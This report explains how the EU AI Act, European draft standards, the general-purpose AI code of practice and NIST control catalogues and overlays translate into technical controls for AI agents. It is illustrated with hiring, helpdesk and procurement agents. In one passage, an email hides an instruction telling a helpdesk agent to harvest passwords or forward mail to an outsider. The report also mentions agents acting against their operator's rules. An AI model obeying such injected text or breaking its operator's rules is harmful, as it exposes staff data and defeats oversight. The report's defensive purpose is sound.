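The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The list of documents under development comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The enquiry dates come from iTeh Standards' catalogue pages for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, and the German deadline comes from DIN (2026), Germany's standards body.

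CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality management standard at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its citation in October. The standard gives providers a recognised way to meet Article 17, but no cited standard is yet devoted to Article 9 on risk management or Article 14 on human oversight.

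ISO/IEC 42001 would not have served the same purpose as EN 18286, even though TheArtOfService's table links it to Article 17. The European Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The British standards body BSI (2026) said in a webinar that existing standards do not map to Article 17 and that EN 18286 takes its structure from the article.

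### Article 9 and two meanings of risk

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, turns this duty into a procedure. The main parts of the two texts correspond roughly as follows.

| Duty in Article 9 | Where the draft deals with it |
|---|---|
| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Clause 6.2, on intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards and risk scenarios |
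| Estimate and evaluate the risks | Clauses 6.3 and 7 |
| Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures | Clause 9, on an order of preference among risk controls |
| Ensure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable" | Clauses 4.4, 9.3 and 10 |
| Test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Clause 8 |
| Take account of what happens once the system is in use | Clause 12 |

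The screening agent's provider might start with the risk that the agent marks down applicants with a CV gap from parental leave. It would estimate how often this happens and how badly it affects people. It could then redesign the agent to ignore such gaps, test the new version and decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. After launch, it might revise its estimates in response to applicants' complaints.

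Both the Act and the draft treat risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The harm meant here is harm to people. In the draft, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC states in the scope that the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guide to AI risk management, builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are normally the objectives of the organisation using the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 also places risk assessment within the organisation's management system.

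The difference could change what the company does about its screening agent. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year because of parental leave, and hardly any of them learn why. The company's own risk may be small, since few people will complain or sue. It could reduce that risk further by buying insurance or by contractually requiring its customers to pay any damages. Neither step would help the applicants or reduce the risk that Article 9 is about.

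ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on people outside the organisation. Dhiman notes that it requires an impact assessment where a system could strongly affect individuals, groups or society. A conscientious company could use this assessment to find the parental leave problem and decide to fix it. But the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law, so certification alone wouldn't show that the company had met Article 9.

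The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, reached a similar view of the international standards in its October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It observed that international work on AI risk tends to take the organisation's point of view, whereas the Act needs standards that focus on risks to people and on particular AI systems. European standards bodies can still reuse parts of the international texts, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. However, the "AI risk assessment" in ISO/IEC 42001 follows similar steps to the risk management required by Article 9 of the Act but has a different focus.

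### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 contains several terms that an engineer cannot test for. The measures must be "appropriate", and someone must judge the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Article 8 adds that providers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The AI Act doesn't define this phrase, but in ISO 14971, the established risk management standard for medical devices, it refers to what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced technique available.

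Lawmakers sometimes define one vague term with other vague terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. A system not made for this purpose can avoid the ban if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law, list examples such as refusal training and runtime guardrails on prompts. Safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Engineers can learn from this which techniques to consider, but not what failure rate is acceptable.

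The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The decision that lawmakers left to the standards committee has therefore passed to the provider.

As a result, two companies could follow the same procedure and reach different answers. One might accept a screening agent that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in 100, while the other might accept no more than one in 1,000. If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, both companies could claim the presumption of conformity. The draft limits this freedom somewhat. Management needs a policy for setting the criteria, and one annex discusses the objective evidence for them. An authority could also argue that one in 100 is unlawful despite the presumption, but it would then have to decide on the right number itself, because neither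 the Act nor the draft specifies one.

### Can a technical standard settle a question of rights?

The draft's introduction describes its approach as "product-safety-focused". This works well for a heater that might burn someone, because engineers can measure its surface temperature and doctors broadly agree on what counts as a burn. It is less clear that the approach works for discrimination or privacy.

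One objection is that rights don't always depend on probability. If the screening agent rejects a woman because she took parental leave, a court will ask whether the law allows her to be treated that way, and a low error rate across all applicants wouldn't make it lawful. Another is that protection of fundamental rights varies, as an annex to the draft acknowledges, so a single threshold might be too strict in one setting and too lax in another.

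The legitimacy of standard-setting is also disputed. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, says that standardisation is arguably where the real rule-making would happen. On this view, a technical committee would make political decisions without the public scrutiny a parliament receives. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerned transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the backgrounds of the experts on JTC 21.

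Supporters can reply that somebody has to turn a right into a test, and that without a standard each company will do so alone. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so an applicant can still sue under discrimination law, and a data protection authority can still act, whatever standard the provider followed. Standards can also bring rights into ordinary engineering work. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, the quality management standard covers consultation on fundamental rights and estimates of the effects on people. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft the standard, expects it to bring stronger safeguards.

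These replies are convincing for procedure, since a committee can reasonably decide whom a provider should consult, which error rates it should measure and what it should record. The replies are much weaker on how much interference with a right is justified. The drafters avoided that question by leaving out acceptable levels of risk, so a company with a financial interest in the answer decides it first.

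### Why lawmakers leave such words open

A good reason not to write numbers into the Act itself is that they could become outdated before lawmakers change them. The 450 square centimetres per hen in the earlier example stayed in the law until lawmakers adopted a new directive, and AI changes faster than hen cages. Even the Digital Omnibus, which the EU treated as urgent, took almost eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its adoption in July 2026. A maximum error rate that seemed demanding in 2024 might be easy to meet by 2027, and providers would have little legal reason to do better.

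The Act also covers very different systems. A five-second delay in stopping an agent might be harmless if the agent ranks CVs but disastrous if it controls a power grid. The word "appropriate" lets the same article apply to both. It also allows for differences between companies. Article 17, for example, lets a small provider run a simpler quality management system, as long as the provider keeps the degree of rigour and level of protection needed for its AI to comply.

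This argument supports open-ended terms in the law, where a more detailed text can specify them later, but it gives less support to using them at every level. A standard for hiring systems could set a maximum error rate, or at least a method for choosing one, without restricting hospitals. JTC 21's current drafts apply across sectors, so they can't easily be that specific.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

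The standards under development concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and often power agents, the Act instead provides for a voluntary code of practice. Outside experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

Article 55 of the Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Among other duties, the provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

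The code translates this duty in two steps. Commitment 9, in its chapter on safety and security, is a promise to set up processes for tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. Measure 9.3 then sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the time the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
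- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

This is a much more definite translation than the draft on risk management gives for "acceptable". An engineer can build an alert that warns staff on the first day and a form that collects the details for the report. An auditor can check the timing by comparing two dates. The provider still has to judge whether its model contributed to an incident. If a customer's agent deletes a hospital's records, the cause might be the model, the customer's software or the access the hospital gave the agent.

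Signing the code gives a provider an accepted way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing doesn't shift the burden of proof, because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus. For this reason, lawmakers removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

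### How late standards moved the deadlines

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. Standards were due a year earlier, but in April 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. CEN and CENELEC then took what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they brought in a small group to finish six delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well.

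Skipping the vote saves time, but the committee will not address comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. The first version could therefore go to the Commission with known objections unanswered.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement;
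- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Late standards were an important reason for the change, but the recitals also mention the late arrival of common specifications and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. Together, these delays threatened to raise costs so much that lawmakers no longer considered the original date justified.

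The Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are ready in time, but the duties will begin on the new dates even if those measures, including the standards, are not ready. iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If the logging standard takes as long after publication, the Commission will cite it around the start of September 2027, only three months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

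If a provider has put a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company could therefore launch a screening agent for private employers in November 2027 and keep it outside the new duties for years, as long as it does not change the design significantly. Replacing the agent's underlying language model might well count as a significant change, so this exemption may be less useful for agents than for products that stay the same after sale.

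### How agents fit the Act's categories

The Act has no separate rules for AI agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares eleven legal and policy texts, points out that the Act does not define agentic AI and covers it under the general definition of an AI system. The provider's duties then depend largely on the system's intended purpose. Dhiman notes that critics object to this classification because it relies on a list drawn up beforehand instead of measuring the risk in context. The high-risk duties may therefore not apply to the purchasing agent, even if it has access to the company's bank account.

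Osmond and Jego argue that a fixed intended purpose suits agents badly because an agent chooses its own steps. Their further claim that all of an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable to the developer goes too far. They themselves observe, in criticising the UK's data protection regulator, that an agent's instructions and tools limit what it can do. A developer can't predict every email an agent will send, but can foresee that an agent with email access may send one to the wrong person. Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, which is more manageable than predicting each action. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider should consider what happens when its agent negotiates with someone else's.

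Their second criticism is about the division between providers and deployers. They describe a company that takes a freely available language model, adds software that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. They think the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible for what the combination does. This case seems easier than they suggest. The company has developed an AI system, and if it puts that system into service under its own name, it fits the Act's definition of a provider.

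A ready-made agent raises a harder problem, because the customer may have to manage risks inside a product that it cannot examine properly. If a company buys an agent sold for general office work and uses it to screen applicants, it has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under Article 25, the company then becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Digital Omnibus strengthened the customer's position by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

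Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. This may help the customer get some of the missing information. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The provider of an agent built from a commercial model and a dozen open-source tools would therefore have a right to an agreement about the model but not about the tools, although a badly designed tool may let the agent delete a file.

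Who supervises an agent depends partly on who made its model. The AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group developed both the agent and its general-purpose model. If an unrelated company builds an agent on the same model, a national authority is usually responsible. Two similar agents could therefore be supervised by different authorities, each with its own view of what "appropriate" means.

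Guidance may settle some of these points. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover complex and interconnected systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus also introduced the term "Agentic AI" into the Act, in a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine. The list places it under "other emerging AI technologies" and does not define it. Such an assessor will rarely examine a hiring agent, because the agent's provider normally carries out the assessment itself.

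## From frameworks to catalogues of controls

The AI Act's duties and the AI RMF's outcomes describe what an organisation should achieve. To find safeguards that achieve it, many organisations turn to catalogues from computer security, such as NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020).

### The parts of a control

NIST explains the format with AU-4, a control on storage for audit records. The control statement requires the organisation to set aside enough storage to meet its retention requirements, which are left as a blank in square brackets for the organisation to fill in. A discussion explains that the purpose is to avoid losing records when the storage fills up. An enhancement, AU-4(1), adds that the organisation must move the records to a different system at a frequency it chooses. The entry also lists related controls and references.

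An organisation that adopts an enhancement must also adopt the base control. The number in brackets is only a label, so AU-4(1) is not necessarily more important or demanding than an enhancement with a higher number.

The blanks, or organisation-defined parameters, are either "assignments", where the organisation can enter any value, or "selections", where it picks from a list that NIST supplies. An organisation can also use one control several times with different values, for example to require stricter logging for an agent that spends money than for one that books meeting rooms.

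Once the organisation fills in a blank, the value becomes part of the control, and assessors test the system against the completed statement. A company that writes "once a year" for a review passes if it does the review once a year. NIST expects organisations to base their values on laws, policies and risk assessments, but an assessor who only compares the system with the completed statement won't discover that a value was a poor choice. The discussion is guidance to use as needed, and a system can meet the statement without following it.

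### From a baseline to an overlay

SP 800-53 is too large for most organisations to implement in full, so they usually start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of its controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and a separate one for privacy. To choose a security baseline, an organisation separately rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see information), integrity (information or software changes improperly) and availability (people can't use the system when they need it). It then uses the baseline that matches the highest of the three ratings.

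Suppose the company with the purchasing agent also wants a helpdesk agent, which reads email sent to the IT support address and files a ticket for each problem. The company might rate availability as low, because staff could file tickets by hand for a few days. But people send personal details and sometimes passwords to IT support, so it rates confidentiality as moderate, and the moderate baseline applies. STIGViewer's copy of the catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, lists the least privilege control, AC-6, in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one. If the company had rated everything as low, the baseline would not have required it to limit the agent's access to what its task needs.

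Next the company tailors the baseline. It removes controls that don't apply, replaces any it can't carry out with others that give similar protection, and adds controls for risks the baseline misses. It also writes guidance for its engineers and fills in the blanks in the controls. Lubell, who had the idea for a software tool to help with tailoring, gives minimum password length as an example of a blank.

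If many organisations need to tailor a baseline for the same kind of system, someone can do it once and publish the result as an overlay. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes overlays as a way to build consensus on a starting point for specific circumstances. An overlay can contain controls, enhancements, guidance and parameter values. The parameter values may be the most useful part for the helpdesk agent, as the following example shows.

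### Two ways to fill in the same controls

AC-6 requires an organisation to allow only the access that users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", need for their assigned tasks. An agent fits this description, although NIST wrote it before anyone used such agents. The statement of AC-6 has no blank for the company to fill in, but the company makes an equally important choice when it defines the agent's task.

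One of its enhancements, AC-6(2), does have a blank, which the organisation fills in by choosing which security functions it covers. As worded in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AC-6(2)*, the enhancement requires people with access to those functions to use ordinary accounts for other work.

AU-2, on event logging, has more blanks. As Open Security Architecture's *AU-02 Event Logging* sets out, the organisation lists the types of event its system can log, chooses which of them to log and how often, and gives a rationale for the choice. It must also review the choice at a frequency it sets. The company could fill in these controls for its helpdesk agent in either of these ways:

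| What the company decides | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task (AC-6) | Turn each new message to IT support into a ticket | Help staff with IT problems that come up in email |
| Access that follows from the task | Read the new message, create a ticket | Read and search all staff mailboxes, create and edit tickets |
| Security functions (AC-6(2)) | Managing user accounts, mailbox permissions and forwarding rules | Managing user accounts |
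| Events to log (AU-2) | Every message opened, every ticket created or changed, every refused request | Every ticket created |
| Rationale (AU-2) | Investigators can trace a ticket back to the message behind it | The tickets show what the agent did |
| Review of the choice (AU-2) | Every quarter and whenever the agent gets a new tool | Every three years |

Now suppose an attacker emails IT support about a broken printer and hides an instruction in the message, telling the agent to search for emails containing passwords and copy them into the ticket. The ticket system automatically sends each ticket to whoever reported the problem. This attack is a prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads as data works as a command.

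In the strict version, the agent may still try to obey, but it can't search any mailbox, so the attacker gets back little more than a description of the printer. The log contains the refused request and the message that led to it. In the loose version, the agent can collect passwords from the whole company and send them to the attacker. The log shows only that the agent created a ticket at 10.14. The ticket would reveal the theft to anyone who read it, but investigators could not tell which mailboxes the agent had searched or whether it had read anything else.

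Letting the company choose what counts as a security function creates another risk. If changing forwarding rules isn't on its list, AC-6(2) doesn't stop the company from letting the agent change them with its everyday account. A hidden instruction could then make the agent forward all future mail to an outsider.

The loose version can still satisfy the text of both controls. An agent with such a broad task arguably needs access to all the mailboxes. AU-2 doesn't require the organisation to log any particular event, and its discussion, in STIGViewer's copy, allows an organisation to leave off logging of every file access to avoid slowing the system down. An assessor's best objection would be to the rationale, because AU-2 requires the organisation to explain why the events it chose are adequate for investigating incidents. A strict assessor would reject "The tickets show what the agent did"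 because the tickets plainly don't show what the agent read, while a lenient one might only check that a rationale exists.

A company that fills in its own blanks also has a financial interest in the answers, as it does when it sets acceptable risk levels under the draft European standard. Someone else can fill them in instead. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, prescribes many of the values. An overlay for AI agents could do something similar by requiring, for example, a log entry whenever an agent opens a document or uses a tool.

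### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST started work on AI overlays in 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. The project became COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, lists five use cases:

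- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates future outcomes from past data;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Organisations don't have to use them, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

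When NIST last updated the page, on 20 October 2026, it listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no overlay for agents and no full draft for any other use case. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) moved that goal to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. It put agents last in the order of release and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

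The outline shows how NIST builds an overlay. NIST's experts map each attack in the agency's list of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53. They assume that the organisation already has the moderate baseline, identify which of the mapped controls belong to it, and then tailor the controls to the use case. The outline works through 11 sample controls, five from the moderate baseline and six additions to it, and proposes nearly 50 more, including AU-2.

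All 11 samples have new text in the discussion, but only one has a new parameter value and none has a new requirement. The AC-6 entry, for example, now explains that least privilege applies to AI agents, and suggests that organisations consider giving separate, unshared identities to training pipelines and other automated components. The loose version of the helpdesk agent would fall short of this good advice. But because the advice is in the discussion, an assessor who tests only the completed statement has no reason to fail a company that ignores it.

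The one new value is in RA-5, on scanning for vulnerabilities. NIST fills in the blank for how often to scan with "at system deployment", after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two are an improvement, since a company that changes its model can't wait for the next annual scan. The third still leaves the interval to the company, which also has to decide which changes are significant. NIST asked for comments on the level of detail, so the final overlays may be more specific.

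### Lists of threats and lists of controls

Several other catalogues cover AI, but they contain different kinds of entries. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists management controls, and an organisation must document why it selected the ones it did. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It contains 243 control objectives, labelled with the types of threat they address and the parties responsible for them.

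The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, by contrast, is a list of threats from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. One entry, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", applies to an agent that uses its access to read mailboxes for an attacker. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes techniques attackers use against AI systems and includes real cases. Both suggest mitigations, but they are organised by what can go wrong.

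Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (ARC) combines the two. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) describes ARC as relating an agent's components, design and capabilities to risks and technical controls. A team can begin with what its agent can do instead of a list of attacks.

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | A use for the helpdesk agent |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | A security or privacy control, often with blanks | Limit the agent's access and decide what to log |
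| ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A | A control on how the organisation manages AI | Make somebody responsible for the agent and document its purpose |
| AI Controls Matrix | A control objective | Divide the work between the company and its model supplier |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A threat to agents | Check whether outsiders could misuse the agent's access |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | Test the agent with an instruction hidden in an email |
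| ARC | A capability, component or design choice, with its risks and controls | Start from the fact that the agent reads email from strangers |

A company can comply with a list of controls, but with a list of threats it can only show that it has considered each one and done something about it. This requires a mapping from threats to controls, and the controls mapped to a threat may help in different ways. Filtering incoming email might prevent some prompt injections. Least privilege doesn't prevent any, but it limits the damage. Logging only helps the company find out what happened. A table that links all three controls to "prompt injection" doesn't show this difference, and the set theory labels used for comparing two requirements can't express it either.

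NIST's outline lists "relevant" attacks under each control, including two under AC-6, without stating whether the control prevents, limits or detects them. The lists also stay the same however the company fills in the control. Both versions of the helpdesk agent would have the same attacks listed under AC-6, although the control offers almost no protection in the loose version.

Cuneo and colleagues propose a more demanding method. For each risk, the company specifies what must be true, where in the system it must be true, and how the company will demonstrate it. It then rates each candidate safeguard as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last rating prevents the company from counting a tool it has bought but never tested on the agent in question. Cuneo and colleagues have so far applied the method only to a fictional bank, and they acknowledge that it still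 needs empirical evaluation.

The threat list also determines which controls the mapper looks for. NIST's overlays start from a taxonomy of attacks, so the method can miss failures that involve no attacker, such as the helpdesk agent misunderstanding an ordinary email and closing 300 open tickets. SP 800-53 itself also covers human error and structural failures, and the outline proposes adding some controls that would help, such as SI-17 on fail-safe procedures. But a control that addresses only accidents could be excluded at the first step.

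The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recognise such failures in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. Threat lists also change. The overlays use the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, but Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) has since presented a draft of a new one, so NIST may have to redo some of the mapping before it finishes the overlays.

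### Identity and authorisation for agents

AC-6 and AU-2 both depend on the system correctly identifying who is acting. This often fails with agents, because many people give an agent their own password. If Alice in IT support does this and the agent opens 4,000 messages overnight, the mail server records that Alice opened them. The company has logged every event it promised to log, but under the wrong name. Alice's account may also give the agent access to the payroll system, which it doesn't need.

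The catalogue already requires organisations to identify users and processes and limit their access, but it doesn't explain how an agent can prove who it is, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project on this problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

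One of the proposed standards, OAuth, could handle much of this for the helpdesk agent. The agent would have its own identity, and Alice or her employer would authorise it to read new messages in the support mailbox. An authorisation server would issue a token, a piece of data that records what the agent may do and for how long. The agent would send the token with each request, and the mail server would check it before releasing a message. The company could then see from the log that the agent acted on Alice's behalf, and could withdraw the agent's access without changing Alice's password.

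The details of the token matter as much as the blanks in a control. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two members of the project, warns that anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime limits the damage, and a protocol called DPoP can make the agent prove that it holds a secret key tied to the token. Traditional tokens also tend to grant broad access, such as to a whole mailbox. Newer specifications allow narrower permissions and aim to reduce access when one agent passes work to another, so that the second doesn't receive more than the first.

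Some of the questions in the concept paper have no settled answer. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The problem doesn't arise for the strict helpdesk agent because its task is so narrow. But an agent that has to find out why a server crashed might need any of a hundred log files, and the company would either grant access to all of them or make the agent ask each time. According to the blog post, if agents ask too often, people get into the habit of clicking "allow" without thinking. Another question is how to handle combined data, since an agent allowed to read each of two sources might combine them into something its user shouldn't see.

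The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, describes a similar mismatch between the fine-grained decisions that agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. Even perfect guidance from the NCCoE project would therefore solve only part of the problem. The project's initial scope is also limited to agents inside an organisation, so it excludes an outside customer's agent that emails the helpdesk.

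The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By autumn 2026 the centre had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST NCCoE), was still inviting feedback. A second blog post, on design principles, followed in late October. The planned practice guide, which was to include examples built and tested in the centre's laboratory, had not appeared.

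### Reusing security controls for AI

The main argument for reuse is that organisations don't have to start again. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many already implement SP 800-53 and have processes for planning controls and assessing whether they work. Their staff and assessors know what evidence to ask for under AU-2. A new AI system can also inherit "common controls" that serve the whole organisation. The helpdesk agent could rely on the company's existing sign-in system, backups and locked server room, so its owners would only need to deal with what is specific to the agent. But a fault in a shared control can affect every system that depends on it.

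Reusing existing controls also suits many of the ways agents fail. Shared passwords, permanent access keys and excessive permissions caused security incidents long before language models, and the remedies are well understood. A company that invented a separate set of "AI controls" might overlook those remedies.

The fit is much worse for harms such as discrimination, because confidentiality, integrity and availability describe what can happen to information and systems. When the applicant-screening agent marks down people who took parental leave, none of the three is breached, since nobody has stolen or altered any data and the agent remains available.

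This gap affects one of the two use cases in NIST's predictive AI outline, a system that scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. The outline mentions bias only once, in text added to the discussion of CM-4, which requires an organisation to analyse the impact of changes. The added text warns that a small change in configuration could introduce bias. The required analysis might catch an update that makes the system unfair, but not a system that was unfair from the start. SI-18, one of the controls proposed for inclusion, covers the quality of personal data. It could help an applicant whose CV the system had recorded wrongly, but a system can also discriminate using correct data.

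SP 800-53 could be used to address discrimination better. SA-15(1) requires developers to define quality metrics and show that they have met them, and the outline adds that organisations shouldn't deploy a model that fails. A company could include the difference in rejection rates between parents and other applicants in its metrics. But the outline presents the metrics as benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, so a company that follows it closely could measure only security. NIST also invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and could add one on discrimination.

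Even then, security assessors' experience would help less. They could check that the company had chosen a metric and met its target, but they would need to understand statistics and employment law to judge whether the metric was suitable and the target strict enough. Assessing passwords and logs doesn't normally require that knowledge.

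## From a written control to a mechanism inside an agent

Once a company has filled in the blanks in a control, someone has to decide whether software can carry it out and, if so, which part of the system will do it. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes a five-step method for making these decisions. He demonstrates it on an invented procurement agent but does not test it empirically. He also worked mainly from public summaries of the ISO standards, not from their individual clauses.

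### Koch's five steps

The first step is to extract the objective from a standard or a company policy. Koch's agent searches supplier catalogues, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and writes to vendors. Two of its five requirements are that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders and that a person must approve purchases above €5,000. The threshold is Koch's illustration and doesn't come from ISO or NIST.

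The second step is to rewrite the objective as a tuple, a fixed list of seven parts, which Koch writes as κ = ⟨*a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o*⟩. He describes the whole tuple for the vendor rule but only the mechanism and the evidence for the €5,000 rule, so the other entries below are one way to complete that tuple.

| Part | Approved vendors | Purchases above €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: who acts | The procurement agent | The procurement agent, on behalf of a named employee |
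| *x*: type of action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| *r*: what the action affects | A vendor's record | The company's money |
| *φ*: condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The order exceeds €5,000 and has no approval |
| *δ*: decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise deny | Escalate to a manager |
| *ε*: evidence | Signed record of the lookup, the decision and the order | Approval token, requester's identity and time, in a log that nobody can alter |
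| *o*: owner | Procurement department | Finance department |

To write the tuple, the company has to decide things the original sentence left open, such as whether €5,000 includes VAT and whether split orders count as one purchase. The tuple also covers only purchase orders, which is narrower than the "purchases" in the original sentence. If the agent can also pay with a company card, it can buy something for €8,000 without triggering the control.

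In the third step, the company scores how well software could enforce the rule at runtime. A rule is a strong candidate if it is definite, the system can observe the event beforehand, people can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late.

The fourth step assigns the control to one or more layers:

- **Governance:** who owns the rule, where the threshold lies and who may grant exceptions.
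- **Design time:** which tools, data and credentials the agent has.
- **Runtime:** what the system checks before an action goes ahead.
- **Assurance:** logs, audits and incident reviews.

The vendor rule uses two of these layers. At design time, the company gives the agent access only to its own vendor directory. At runtime, software checks the vendor's number before it creates an order. The runtime check is much easier to get right if the agent has no other way to spend money. In every layer, ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to people by default.

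The last step is to name the evidence and the owner. The tuple already has fields for both, so this mostly means checking that they are filled in.

### Why fair ranking fails the test

Another requirement for the agent is that supplier ranking should remain "fair, explainable, and contestable". Koch rates its runtime enforceability as low because the wording is too open-ended for a fixed check. He doesn't score it on each of his six criteria, but applying them shows where it fails.

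| Criterion | Approval above €5,000 | Fair and contestable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The check must come before the order | Unfairness may show only across many rankings |
| What the system can observe beforehand | The amount and the approval | The scores, but not what a supplier would object to |
| How definite the rule is | It contains a number | "Fair" has several meanings |
| Judgement needed | Little | A lot |
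| Reversibility | The vendor may refuse to cancel | Staff can redo a ranking until they sign a contract |
| Clarity of evidence | The log contains an approval or it doesn't | The log contains scores, which don't prove fairness |

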